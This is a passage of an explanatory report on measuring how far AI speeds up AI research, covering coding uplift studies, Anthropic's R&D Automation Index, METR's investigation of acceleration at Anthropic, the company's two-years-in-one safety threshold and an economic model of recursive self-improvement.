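Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced AI's effect from coding activity to software releases. They found that AI raised activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much activity (2.8 / 1.3 ≈ 2.2). Releases are closer to usable results than pull requests are, although a release may contain anything from a single correction to a year's work. If AI leads developers to put more into each release, counting releases understates the gain.

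### Why the gains shrink

AI speeds up some steps more than others, so unfinished work collects in front of the slower ones. The additional work may also be less valuable, because a team that can already carry out its best ideas uses the spare capacity on weaker ones.

In AI research, both effects can occur at once. Suppose a team used to write and run 100 experiments a month and get ten usable improvements from them. With AI it can write 200, but it has enough processors to run only 130. It runs the 130 most promising. The additional 30 rank below the original 100 and yield one more improvement.

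| | Before | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments written | 100 | 200 | +100% |
| Experiments run | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| Usable improvements | 10 | 11 | +10% |

If the team works the same hours and each experiment uses the same amount of computation as before, it now finds 10% more improvements per researcher-hour but 15% fewer per processor-hour. A study that counted code would report a doubling. The effect on the next model could be larger or smaller than 10%, depending on how much the eleventh improvement helps.

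### How much code AI writes

The most widely reported company figure is the share of code that AI writes, which measures use, the first step in the chain. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's engineers produce five times as much as they would alone, even though they write only a fifth of the code themselves. By the end of He and colleagues' study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, which by the same reasoning would mean ten times the output, but they estimated that AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

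Much AI-written code replaces code people would otherwise have written, and people still have to specify and check it. The amount of code is also a weak measure of output. The Decoder reports that Anthropic produces eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but that the real productivity gain is unclear. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

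*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. The company was producing more code per person, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. If an agent-hour counted the same as a human hour, output would have to be seven times what employees produced alone to keep output per hour constant. An agent-hour may cost much less than a human hour, so a useful comparison needs to include its cost.

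Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Time spent overseeing agents is part of the labor the work requires, but a count of merged code leaves it out.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

The share of code written by AI measures automation only in programming. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of automation across AI research as a whole. The index divides the work into 378 task categories, each rated by how far AI has automated it and weighted by staff time.

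The rating scale comes from Epoch AI's _Toward an O*NET for AI R&D_ (2026), which proposes tracking the automation of AI research task by task. Epoch AI argues that forecasts rely too heavily on what is easy to measure, when the important question is how close AI is to doing AI research itself.

The scale has six levels, from AL0, where people work without AI, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, AI at AL3 collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3.

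Weighting by staff time keeps many small categories from dominating the index, but it can also make the index fall when automation saves staff time. Suppose staff spend 50 hours on experiments, 30 on debugging and 20 on planning, and Claude leads only the debugging. The index is 30%. If supervising Claude later takes only five hours, updated weights would give 5 out of 75 hours, or 7%, even though Claude still leads all the debugging. Keeping the old weights avoids this drop, but they gradually stop matching how people spend their time.

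Claude models rated the work using internal records such as Slack messages. Models can rate far more work than people could, but they may misjudge how much direction users gave, and some of that direction may never appear in writing. Changes in the rating model or in how staff document their work could also change the index. Having people rate a sample of the same records, without seeing the model's ratings, would show how large these errors are.

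Even with perfect ratings, the index would not measure improvement efficiency, because it counts neither improvements nor the resources used to produce them. The table shows two hypothetical companies that both match Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26%. In February, each used 10,000 staff-hours and one million processor-hours to make ten equally valuable improvements.

| | Both in February | Company A in August | Company B in August |
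|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI leads | under 1% | 26% | 26% |
| Staff-hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Processor-hours | 1 million | 1 million | 4 million |
| Improvements | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Improvements per 1,000 staff-hours | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Improvements per million processor-hours | 10 | 20 | 5 |

Company A has become more efficient by both measures, while Company B gets half as much improvement from each processor-hour. A third company could hand over 26% of its work to AI and find no more improvements than before. AI can also slow work down while taking part in more of it, as it did in METR's first trial.

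Anthropic has released some figures on its agent use and computation. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. In a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computation for AI research and about 12% of the computation for AI-driven AI research. These figures don't show what improvements resulted or how much AI R&D accelerated overall. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the overall acceleration directly.

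### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI has reported how often its models succeed at real research tasks, with and without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The results without help are much weaker. The futurist Ramez Naam, who is sceptical of runaway self-improvement, reads OpenAI's chart as showing 86% unaided success on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He puts the 80% time horizon at roughly 15 minutes for the first seven months of 2026, with July close to the average. On its own test tasks, METR estimated a horizon of three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, about 12 times as long.

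Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ. OpenAI's results could also stay flat while its models improve, if researchers give newer models harder problems that would take a person the same time. Still, 86% is low for a system that has to work unsupervised. If a project had five such tasks with independent outcomes, the system would complete all five only 47% of the time. An agent that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do better.

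The claim about tasks lasting days is compatible with the 15-minute horizon, because the first allows for human direction and the second does not. Efficiency depends on how much direction the system needs. If a researcher would need two days to do a task alone but only half an hour to guide an AI through it, the saving in labour is large, even though the AI cannot finish unaided. If guidance and checking take a day and a half, most of the saving is gone. Both cases count as successes when human help is allowed, so the success rate would need to be reported with the researcher's time and the computation used.

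### What companies report and why

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their measures for different purposes. Anthropic wants to give the public, governments and other outsiders a better view of AI development while the world considers slowing it down. It plans to let independent evaluators monitor key metrics from inside the company. OpenAI uses its measures to track its progress towards an automated AI researcher, which it aims to build by March 2028. Measuring how much work AI can take over makes sense for both purposes, but it is different from measuring how much improvement the company gets for its resources.

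In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found no systematic reporting by companies, from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors, on three basic quantities: the share of research that AI has automated, the computation that goes to AI-directed experiments, and how far model improvements come from AI-generated ideas. Anthropic's index addresses the first, but only for one company and with a method that is still a prototype.

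The third would come closest to the end of the chain, but it is probably the hardest to measure. An improvement may begin with a person's question, depend on an agent's experiment and succeed because someone noticed an odd result. A company would need a rule for dividing the credit between people and AI, and it could raise its reported AI share by changing that rule.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies for figures that avoid part of this problem, including how fast each company's algorithmic efficiency is growing and how it divides its research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models. If companies also disclosed their total spending, outsiders could calculate how much each further gain in algorithmic efficiency costs and whether that cost is rising or falling, without deciding whether a person or an AI system produced the gain. Uplift studies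 alone cannot supply the elasticity the paper's model needs, which is the percentage increase in research output from a one per cent increase in AI capability.

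## METR's investigation of acceleration at Anthropic

METR staff spent 12 August to 29 October 2026 at Anthropic, investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research there. Anthropic let them examine many figures of the kind that AI companies usually keep confidential. On 5 November, METR published two main estimates. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. Both estimates concern the pace of progress and do not account for the resources that the additional progress required.

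### What METR saw and what it could publish

The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with staff. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's list of the internal data it received, which included:

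- benchmark scores for unreleased models, and how much agents spent on the tasks
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, and in reinforcement learning, where it learns from rewards for successful attempts
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- computation used for training
- spending on AI agents over time
- code volumes, staff surveys and documents about research that AI had done by itself

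In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive, and the interviews excluded some topics for the same reason.

METR then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material.

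Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objects that the public got a conclusion without the evidence. thezvi also wanted fewer redactions, but credits Anthropic with allowing the investigation at all and suggests that Congress ask for the full report.

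Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project supported the main conclusion. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

### How much faster the models improved

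METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The writer Benjamin Todd could not get a clear explanation of how the two indices differ. His best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks (multi-step tasks that use tools), while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics.

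The estimate is the rate at which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025, divided by the rate before then. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and gives the recent rate as 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, the earlier rate would have been about 15 points a year.

| METR's estimate | Pace compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
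| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times | – |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |

METR's central estimates have two different ranges. The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 describes statistical uncertainty about the slopes on one index. The range from 1.3 to 3 is for METR's overall judgement, which also draws on interviews, surveys and the redacted data. That judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks.

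Three unreleased models noticeably affected the result. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October, respectively, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 5.5. METR attributes its higher figure to the newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

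The unreleased models also help distinguish a faster trend from a single jump. thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. After a single jump, later models should return to the old slope, but the unreleased models stayed on a steeper one. However, the three unreleased models may not be independent evidence. dprkay notes that some of their results share dates with public models and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying model. dprkay thinks a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data well.

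The philosopher Toby Ord similarly objects that Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez considers this the strongest objection she has seen. Allowing for that gain, Ord estimates that progress sped up by a factor of only about 1.4. In round numbers, suppose the index used to rise 15 points a year and rose 29 points in the latest year. If the larger run contributed a one-off 8 points, ordinary progress contributed 21, and 21/15 = 1.4.

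METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, this time because Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when compared with its competitors' progress than with its own past. According to Rodriguez, METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks. If Anthropic was catching up, part of the 1.9 reflects a slow start. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but says he ended up convinced.

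It is also uncertain whether the index tracks useful ability. Its tasks are easy to grade, and METR warns that it could exaggerate real improvement. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks generally have this problem. He finds that the 80% time horizon of OpenAI's models on real research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures. The index could also understate improvement. METR observes that scores on mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

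### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

A steeper line does not show what caused the acceleration. METR's estimate that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it applies to October 2026, and METR calls the figure a guess with substantial uncertainty. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Some of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's staff. One researcher told METR that the company had found very promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Staff also said that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, though there were early signs of it making larger contributions on its own. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers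 as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, instead tried to estimate the effect from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's daily code output. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His estimate is also of researchers' output, which can double without models improving twice as fast.

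Timing is another reason to suspect that AI caused the acceleration. The index began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. But many other things changed at Anthropic that year, and METR considered several of them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic is using more computation, but that alone does not explain why the index is rising faster. If training runs had always tripled in size each year and continued to do so, the index would keep rising at its old rate. Ord's objection is compatible with this finding, because computation can follow its usual trend over several years and still arrive in large steps. The finding covers only training runs, not how much a larger supply of processors for experiments may have helped.

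According to Rodriguez, hiring, data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR does not think they explain why it has lasted. A single batch of new data, for example, should raise scores once without changing how fast they rise afterwards. This argument is weaker if the cause continues, because a company that keeps hiring faster or buys new training tasks every month could sustain a faster pace for as long as it does so. METR had records of headcount and data efficiency that could help test this, but the details are not public.

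A breakthrough can also have a lasting effect. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models had a very similar change of pace in mid-to-late 2024. Their scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and then kept rising at roughly that rate. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change in late 2025 could be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

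Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

METR's account is also hard to reconcile with a constant slope since October 2025. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index indicates that AI's role there grew a great deal over the year. If AI caused little of the acceleration at first and 80% of it by October, the total acceleration should have risen, unless other causes weakened at the same time. METR thinks the acceleration may be increasing, and a handful of models may be too few to show a gradual rise. But if the slope has been constant, a single early cause such as reinforcement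 learning would be a simpler explanation.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies to critics of the index that it was the main evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR also says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It is reasonable to give METR's judgement some weight because it saw records of reinforcement learning that could confirm or weaken nostalgebraist's explanation, though outsiders can't tell which the records did.

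METR's study has no comparison group, because nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done over the same year without Claude. Other AI companies are a poor substitute, since they were adopting coding agents too. A better comparison might be possible inside Anthropic. The case that AI caused the acceleration would be much stronger if research areas that adopted agents early sped up before the others did, while staff and computation grew at similar rates in both groups.

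### What 80% of an acceleration means

A share of an acceleration can mean more than one thing. The simplest reading is additive. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI is responsible for 80% of that:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

On this reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times its old level, and the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.18 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) likewise derive from METR's estimates that AI caused an acceleration of about 1.7 times. METR's phrase "perhaps ≈80%" does not specify a formula.

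The causes could also multiply each other's effects. Better training data, for example, may help a team more if the team can test it faster. If AI is responsible for 80% of the 1.9x acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67, and the other causes contribute the remaining factor of about 1.14.

If Anthropic lost its AI tools, its pace of progress would drop from 1.9 to 1.18 under the additive reading, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be otherwise. This assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace, which is probably not quite true. The differences between 1.6, 1.67 and 1.72 are small compared with the uncertainty about the total acceleration. Under the additive reading, an 80% share gives 1.24 if the true total is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3.

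### Anthropic's threshold of two years in one

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one, so the policy depends on separating AI's part of the acceleration from the total. By the time the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely.

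Anthropic's published statements moved closer to that threshold within a few months. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

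That is very close to the threshold, and the uncertainty is far larger than the remaining gap of 0.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also says that the public report understated the overall acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

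In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had criticised an earlier version of the company's argument for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. The autumn interviews describe something like that, with people still directing the research and AI speeding up much of it.

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. METR's later estimate of two is consistent with that lower bound. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, but calls the assessment uncertain.

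A day later, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model, while Anthropic based the filing on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build.

Whether METR's figures put Anthropic over the threshold depends on whether acceleration from causes other than AI counts. Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. But if only AI's contribution counts, METR's central estimate gives an acceleration of roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times, below the threshold of two. If AI accounts for 80% of the speedup and the contributions are additive, total acceleration would have to reach 2.25 times for AI's part alone to amount to a doubling, since 1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 2.

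### From faster progress to higher efficiency

Anthropic could cross this threshold while getting less improvement from each dollar. A pace 1.9 times as fast means higher efficiency only if resource use has grown by a factor of less than 1.9.

Anthropic's resource use has certainly grown, since it has more computation and uses AI agents much more heavily than before. The table shows what a pace of 1.9 would mean, using invented growth figures for three resources.

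| Resource | Growth in monthly use | Gain per unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-hours | 1.5 times | 1.27 times |
| Processor-hours for research and training | 2.5 times | 0.76 times |
| Spending on AI agents | 10 times | 0.19 times |

Here Anthropic would be getting 27% more improvement from each researcher-hour and 24% less from each processor-hour. If the three resources originally made up 40%, 55% and 5% of the cost, and prices have not changed, total spending is about 2.5 times what it was and each dollar buys about 23% less improvement. If computation had grown more slowly, the same acceleration would have meant a gain in efficiency.

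Converting METR's estimate into a real measure of efficiency would require monthly figures since at least March 2024 for:

- hours of research staff working on model capabilities, separate from product and safety work
- processor-hours for experiments and for training runs, adjusted for faster chips
- tokens used by research agents, and what they cost
- spending on data, training tasks and tests from outside suppliers

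The calculation would also have to match costs to the gains they produced, because an experiment in spring may improve a model that finishes training in autumn. If spending is growing quickly, dividing this month's gain by this month's spending makes research look less efficient than it is.

METR received data on several of these inputs, including headcount, training compute and spending on agents, so someone with its access could attempt the calculation. Anthropic could also publish each series as an index, with March 2024 set to 100. This would show how fast each input had grown without describing any research method. McCandlish says Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis of the speed of progress.

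Even with complete data, the answer would depend on how the analyst counts computation. Suppose Anthropic uses four times as much computation each year as the year before, and the index rose 15 points in the earlier year and 29 in the later one. The gain per processor-hour has roughly halved, but the gain per doubling of computation has risen from 7.5 points to 14.5, since a fourfold increase is two doublings. Dividing by processor-hours shows how much computation each additional point took, while dividing by doublings makes more sense if each further point normally requires a constant percentage increase in computation.

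## How much extra research a better model yields

Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while its staff, processors and spending on agents were all growing. Whether AI progress could keep accelerating without that growth depends on how much extra research each better model makes possible. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other researchers use a mathematical model to calculate how large this quantity would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of its current size is below that threshold.

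### The feedback loop

In the model, a better AI system helps with research, the research produces better algorithms, and the algorithms make the next system better for the same training computation. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, which weakens the loop. The model describes this with four quantities:

- C is the AI's capability, a performance level that the paper measures with the ECI.
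- R is research output, the amount of research that people, AI systems and experiments get done together. The paper's own term is "R&D effort".
- A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a given capability takes half as much training computation.
- Ȧ is the speed at which A grows.

The elasticity of research output with respect to capability, ε(R,C), is the percentage increase in research output that comes from a 1% increase in capability, with staff, computation and everything else fixed. This is the paper's closest counterpart to improvement efficiency, because it measures how much more research the same resources yield when the AI gets better. It doesn't measure the resulting gain in capability, since the research still has to lead to better algorithms and then a better model.

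### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ/A, keeps rising while human labour and computation stay fixed. When A rises by 1%, the growth rate rises only if Ȧ rises by more than 1%.

A affects Ȧ in two ways. The direct effect, ε(Ȧ,A), is normally below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The other effect runs through the AI: better algorithms raise capability, capability raises research output, and research output raises Ȧ. Percentage effects multiply along a chain, so the condition is:

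ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,R) × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

Subtracting ε(Ȧ,A) from both sides and dividing by 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) gives:

[ε(Ȧ,R) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))] × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The product on the left is the strength of the loop. When it equals 1, algorithms improve at a constant percentage rate. Below 1, they still improve, but more and more slowly unless someone adds people or processors. Contrary to Good's argument, full automation of research therefore doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because new ideas can become harder to find faster than the AI improves.

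The term in brackets is the return to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains it with researchers as the input. If doubling the number of researchers eventually doubles software efficiency, the return is 1, and if it eventually quadruples efficiency, the return is 2.

### The threshold of 0.15

When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the return to research equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research inputs (R). Algorithmic efficiency triples each year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that research inputs also triple each year, which makes the return ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

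They set ε(C,A) to 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' ECI scores to the logarithm of their training computation. This assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency helps as much as doubling training computation. The condition becomes 1 × ε(R,C) × 6.5 > 1, so ε(R,C) must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

An elasticity normally has no units, but ε(R,C) is in effect measured per ECI point, because the paper defines C as e raised to the power of the ECI score. One more ECI point adds 1 to the logarithm of C, so ε(R,C) is the resulting increase in the logarithm of research output. Converted exactly, the threshold is 17% more research per point, which the paper gives as 15%. A different definition of C would change both elasticities but not their product.

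The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm behind its slope of 6.5, and the threshold depends on it. With natural logarithms, a tenfold increase in training computation adds 15 points. If the slope were 6.5 points per tenfold increase, the threshold would be 0.35. Natural logarithms fit past progress better. With algorithmic efficiency tripling and training computation growing four- to fivefold a year, they imply a gain of 16 to 18 ECI points a year, while base 10 implies about 7. Anthropic's models gained roughly 15 points a year on the company's own version of the index before October 2025.

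The threshold also has a more intuitive derivation. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or about 7 points, and research output had to triple to do it, so each point took about 17% more research than the one before. The acceleration continues if each one-point improvement in the model increases research output by at least as much as the next point will require.

How firm is the 0.15? Other published estimates of algorithmic progress, which the paper also lists, move it a long way:

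| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold for ε(R,C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining of small models) | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 3 times (the paper's choice) | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

The threshold in the last row is probably too low. Tenfold growth and a slope of 6.5 would mean about 24 ECI points a year, far above the recorded rate. If a smaller slope brings the total to 15 points, the threshold is about 0.12.

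Some algorithms may also help only large training runs. If so, better algorithms would bring less than 6.5 points once training computation stopped growing, and the threshold would be higher.

### Two illustrations

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one ECI point more than Claude Opus 4.7. By the paper's calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research 15% more productive. The 15% applies to research as a whole, including experiments, so writing code 15% faster would not be enough.

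The other illustration covers a longer period, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside the first version of Claude Code, when the evidence did not clearly show any uplift. Engineers later reported a fourfold uplift in a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

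The survey and the score are only loosely matched, because the survey accompanied a different model from the one whose score the paper uses. Cunningham and colleagues also think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate and that research needs more than labour. If staff account for a third of the cost of research, as one estimate for model training suggests, and output responds to each input in proportion to its share of that cost, then even a true fourfold uplift raises research output only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point of the score.

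An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold uplift had come with the last eight points, each would have brought a 19% uplift, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the elasticity is probably increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

In METR's informal polls, which are weak evidence, staff reported twice as much uplift from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. That would pass the threshold if the models were less than 4.5 points apart, which is about eight weeks of progress at the company's recent pace. Staff gave the two answers a few months apart, which suggests the gap was wider.

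### Why direct evidence is so scarce

An ordinary uplift trial compares work with and without AI, but estimating the elasticity requires comparing one model with a slightly better one. A finding that AI shortens tasks by 18% does not show how much the next ECI point would help, because no ECI score corresponds to having no AI.

To be usable in the model, a study would have to report both AI models' scores and the change in completed research when teams have the same staff hours, processor hours and AI budget. Suppose teams using a model that scores 154 produce 30% more research than teams using one that scores 150. That is about 7% more research per point, and the strength of the loop would be 0.43. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of this kind, but none exists yet.

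The choice of index is another difficulty, because the ECI covers many skills and only those that help with AI research matter to the loop. A one-point gain may add a lot of research if it comes from better agentic coding, but none if it comes from better chemistry.

The paper also describes an indirect way to estimate the elasticity from spending. It treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one, and older data suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15% to 30% more copies. If a company divides its budget well, the elasticity is this percentage multiplied by the share of research spending used to run AI models. With a share of 10%, the elasticity is 0.015 to 0.03. An elasticity of 0.15 would require a share of at least 50%.

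No company publishes that share, though it may be growing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computation going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not give the starting level. The 15% to 30% range is also uncertain, because it combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

Spending more on running the same model seems to help only up to a point. Cunningham and others at METR had agents speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, and compared their cost with that of human contributors. The humans needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1% speed-up. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A company therefore can't count on more copies of a weaker model to make up for not having a better one. The test used one narrow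 task and doesn't show how much further a better model would have got.

### What the 1.9-fold acceleration adds

METR's later estimate does not change the threshold, which depends on how much research each further point takes. Under some strong assumptions, the estimate can provide some information about the strength of the loop.

Suppose staff and computation keep growing at their usual rates, and call the strength of the loop s. Each gain leads to a second gain s times as large, then a third s² times as large as the first, and so on. Progress is therefore 1/(1 − s) times as fast as it would be without the loop. A loop of strength 0.5 doubles the pace of progress, which then stays at that level.

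If AI is responsible for 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration, it raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. That gives s = 1 − 1/1.7 = 0.41 and an elasticity of 0.06, which is between the 3% and 9% per point from the staff survey. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold.

The calculation assumes that points on Anthropic's index are equivalent to ECI points, that METR's guess of 80% is right, and that AI added almost nothing before October 2025. Its weakest assumption is that the pace has settled at its new level. If the feedback arrives in rounds, a loop of strength 0.7 multiplies the pace by 1.7 after the first round but by 3.3 in the end. A loop of strength 1 multiplies it by 2, then 3, then 4, without settling. Because the formula assumes a settled pace, it can never give a strength of 1 or more. Better evidence of a loop that strong would be a pace that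 kept rising while staff and computation grew no faster than before.

### Naam's estimate and the best reply to it

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same product of elasticities, his estimate puts the loop's current strength between 0.1 and 0.2. The spending route gives the same range if 10% of research spending goes on running AI models, although he may have reached his estimate differently.

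According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, his reasons include diminishing returns. Each rise in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and continued acceleration would require exponentially more computation and money. He also saw no sign that progress had accelerated yet.

METR's investigation, published two months later, is the best reply. A loop of strength 0.1 to 0.2 should make progress only 11% to 25% faster, but METR's central figures imply that AI has made it about 70% faster. According to The Indian Express, METR also found no evidence of significant bottlenecks to further progress. However, thezvi points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

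The reply is strong only if METR's central estimate is about right. If the total acceleration were 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, AI's contribution would be about 1.24 and the strength of the loop would be 0.19, which is consistent with Naam's estimate.

Noahpinion also reports a different reply from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Within a few years, AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving a famous open problem, and Patel argues that AI research resembles this kind of mathematics. If he is right, the elasticity could rise sharply, and today's value would be a poor guide to its future value. Naam accepts that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill are also uncertain. In a note for METR, they call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

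### The delay before an improvement helps

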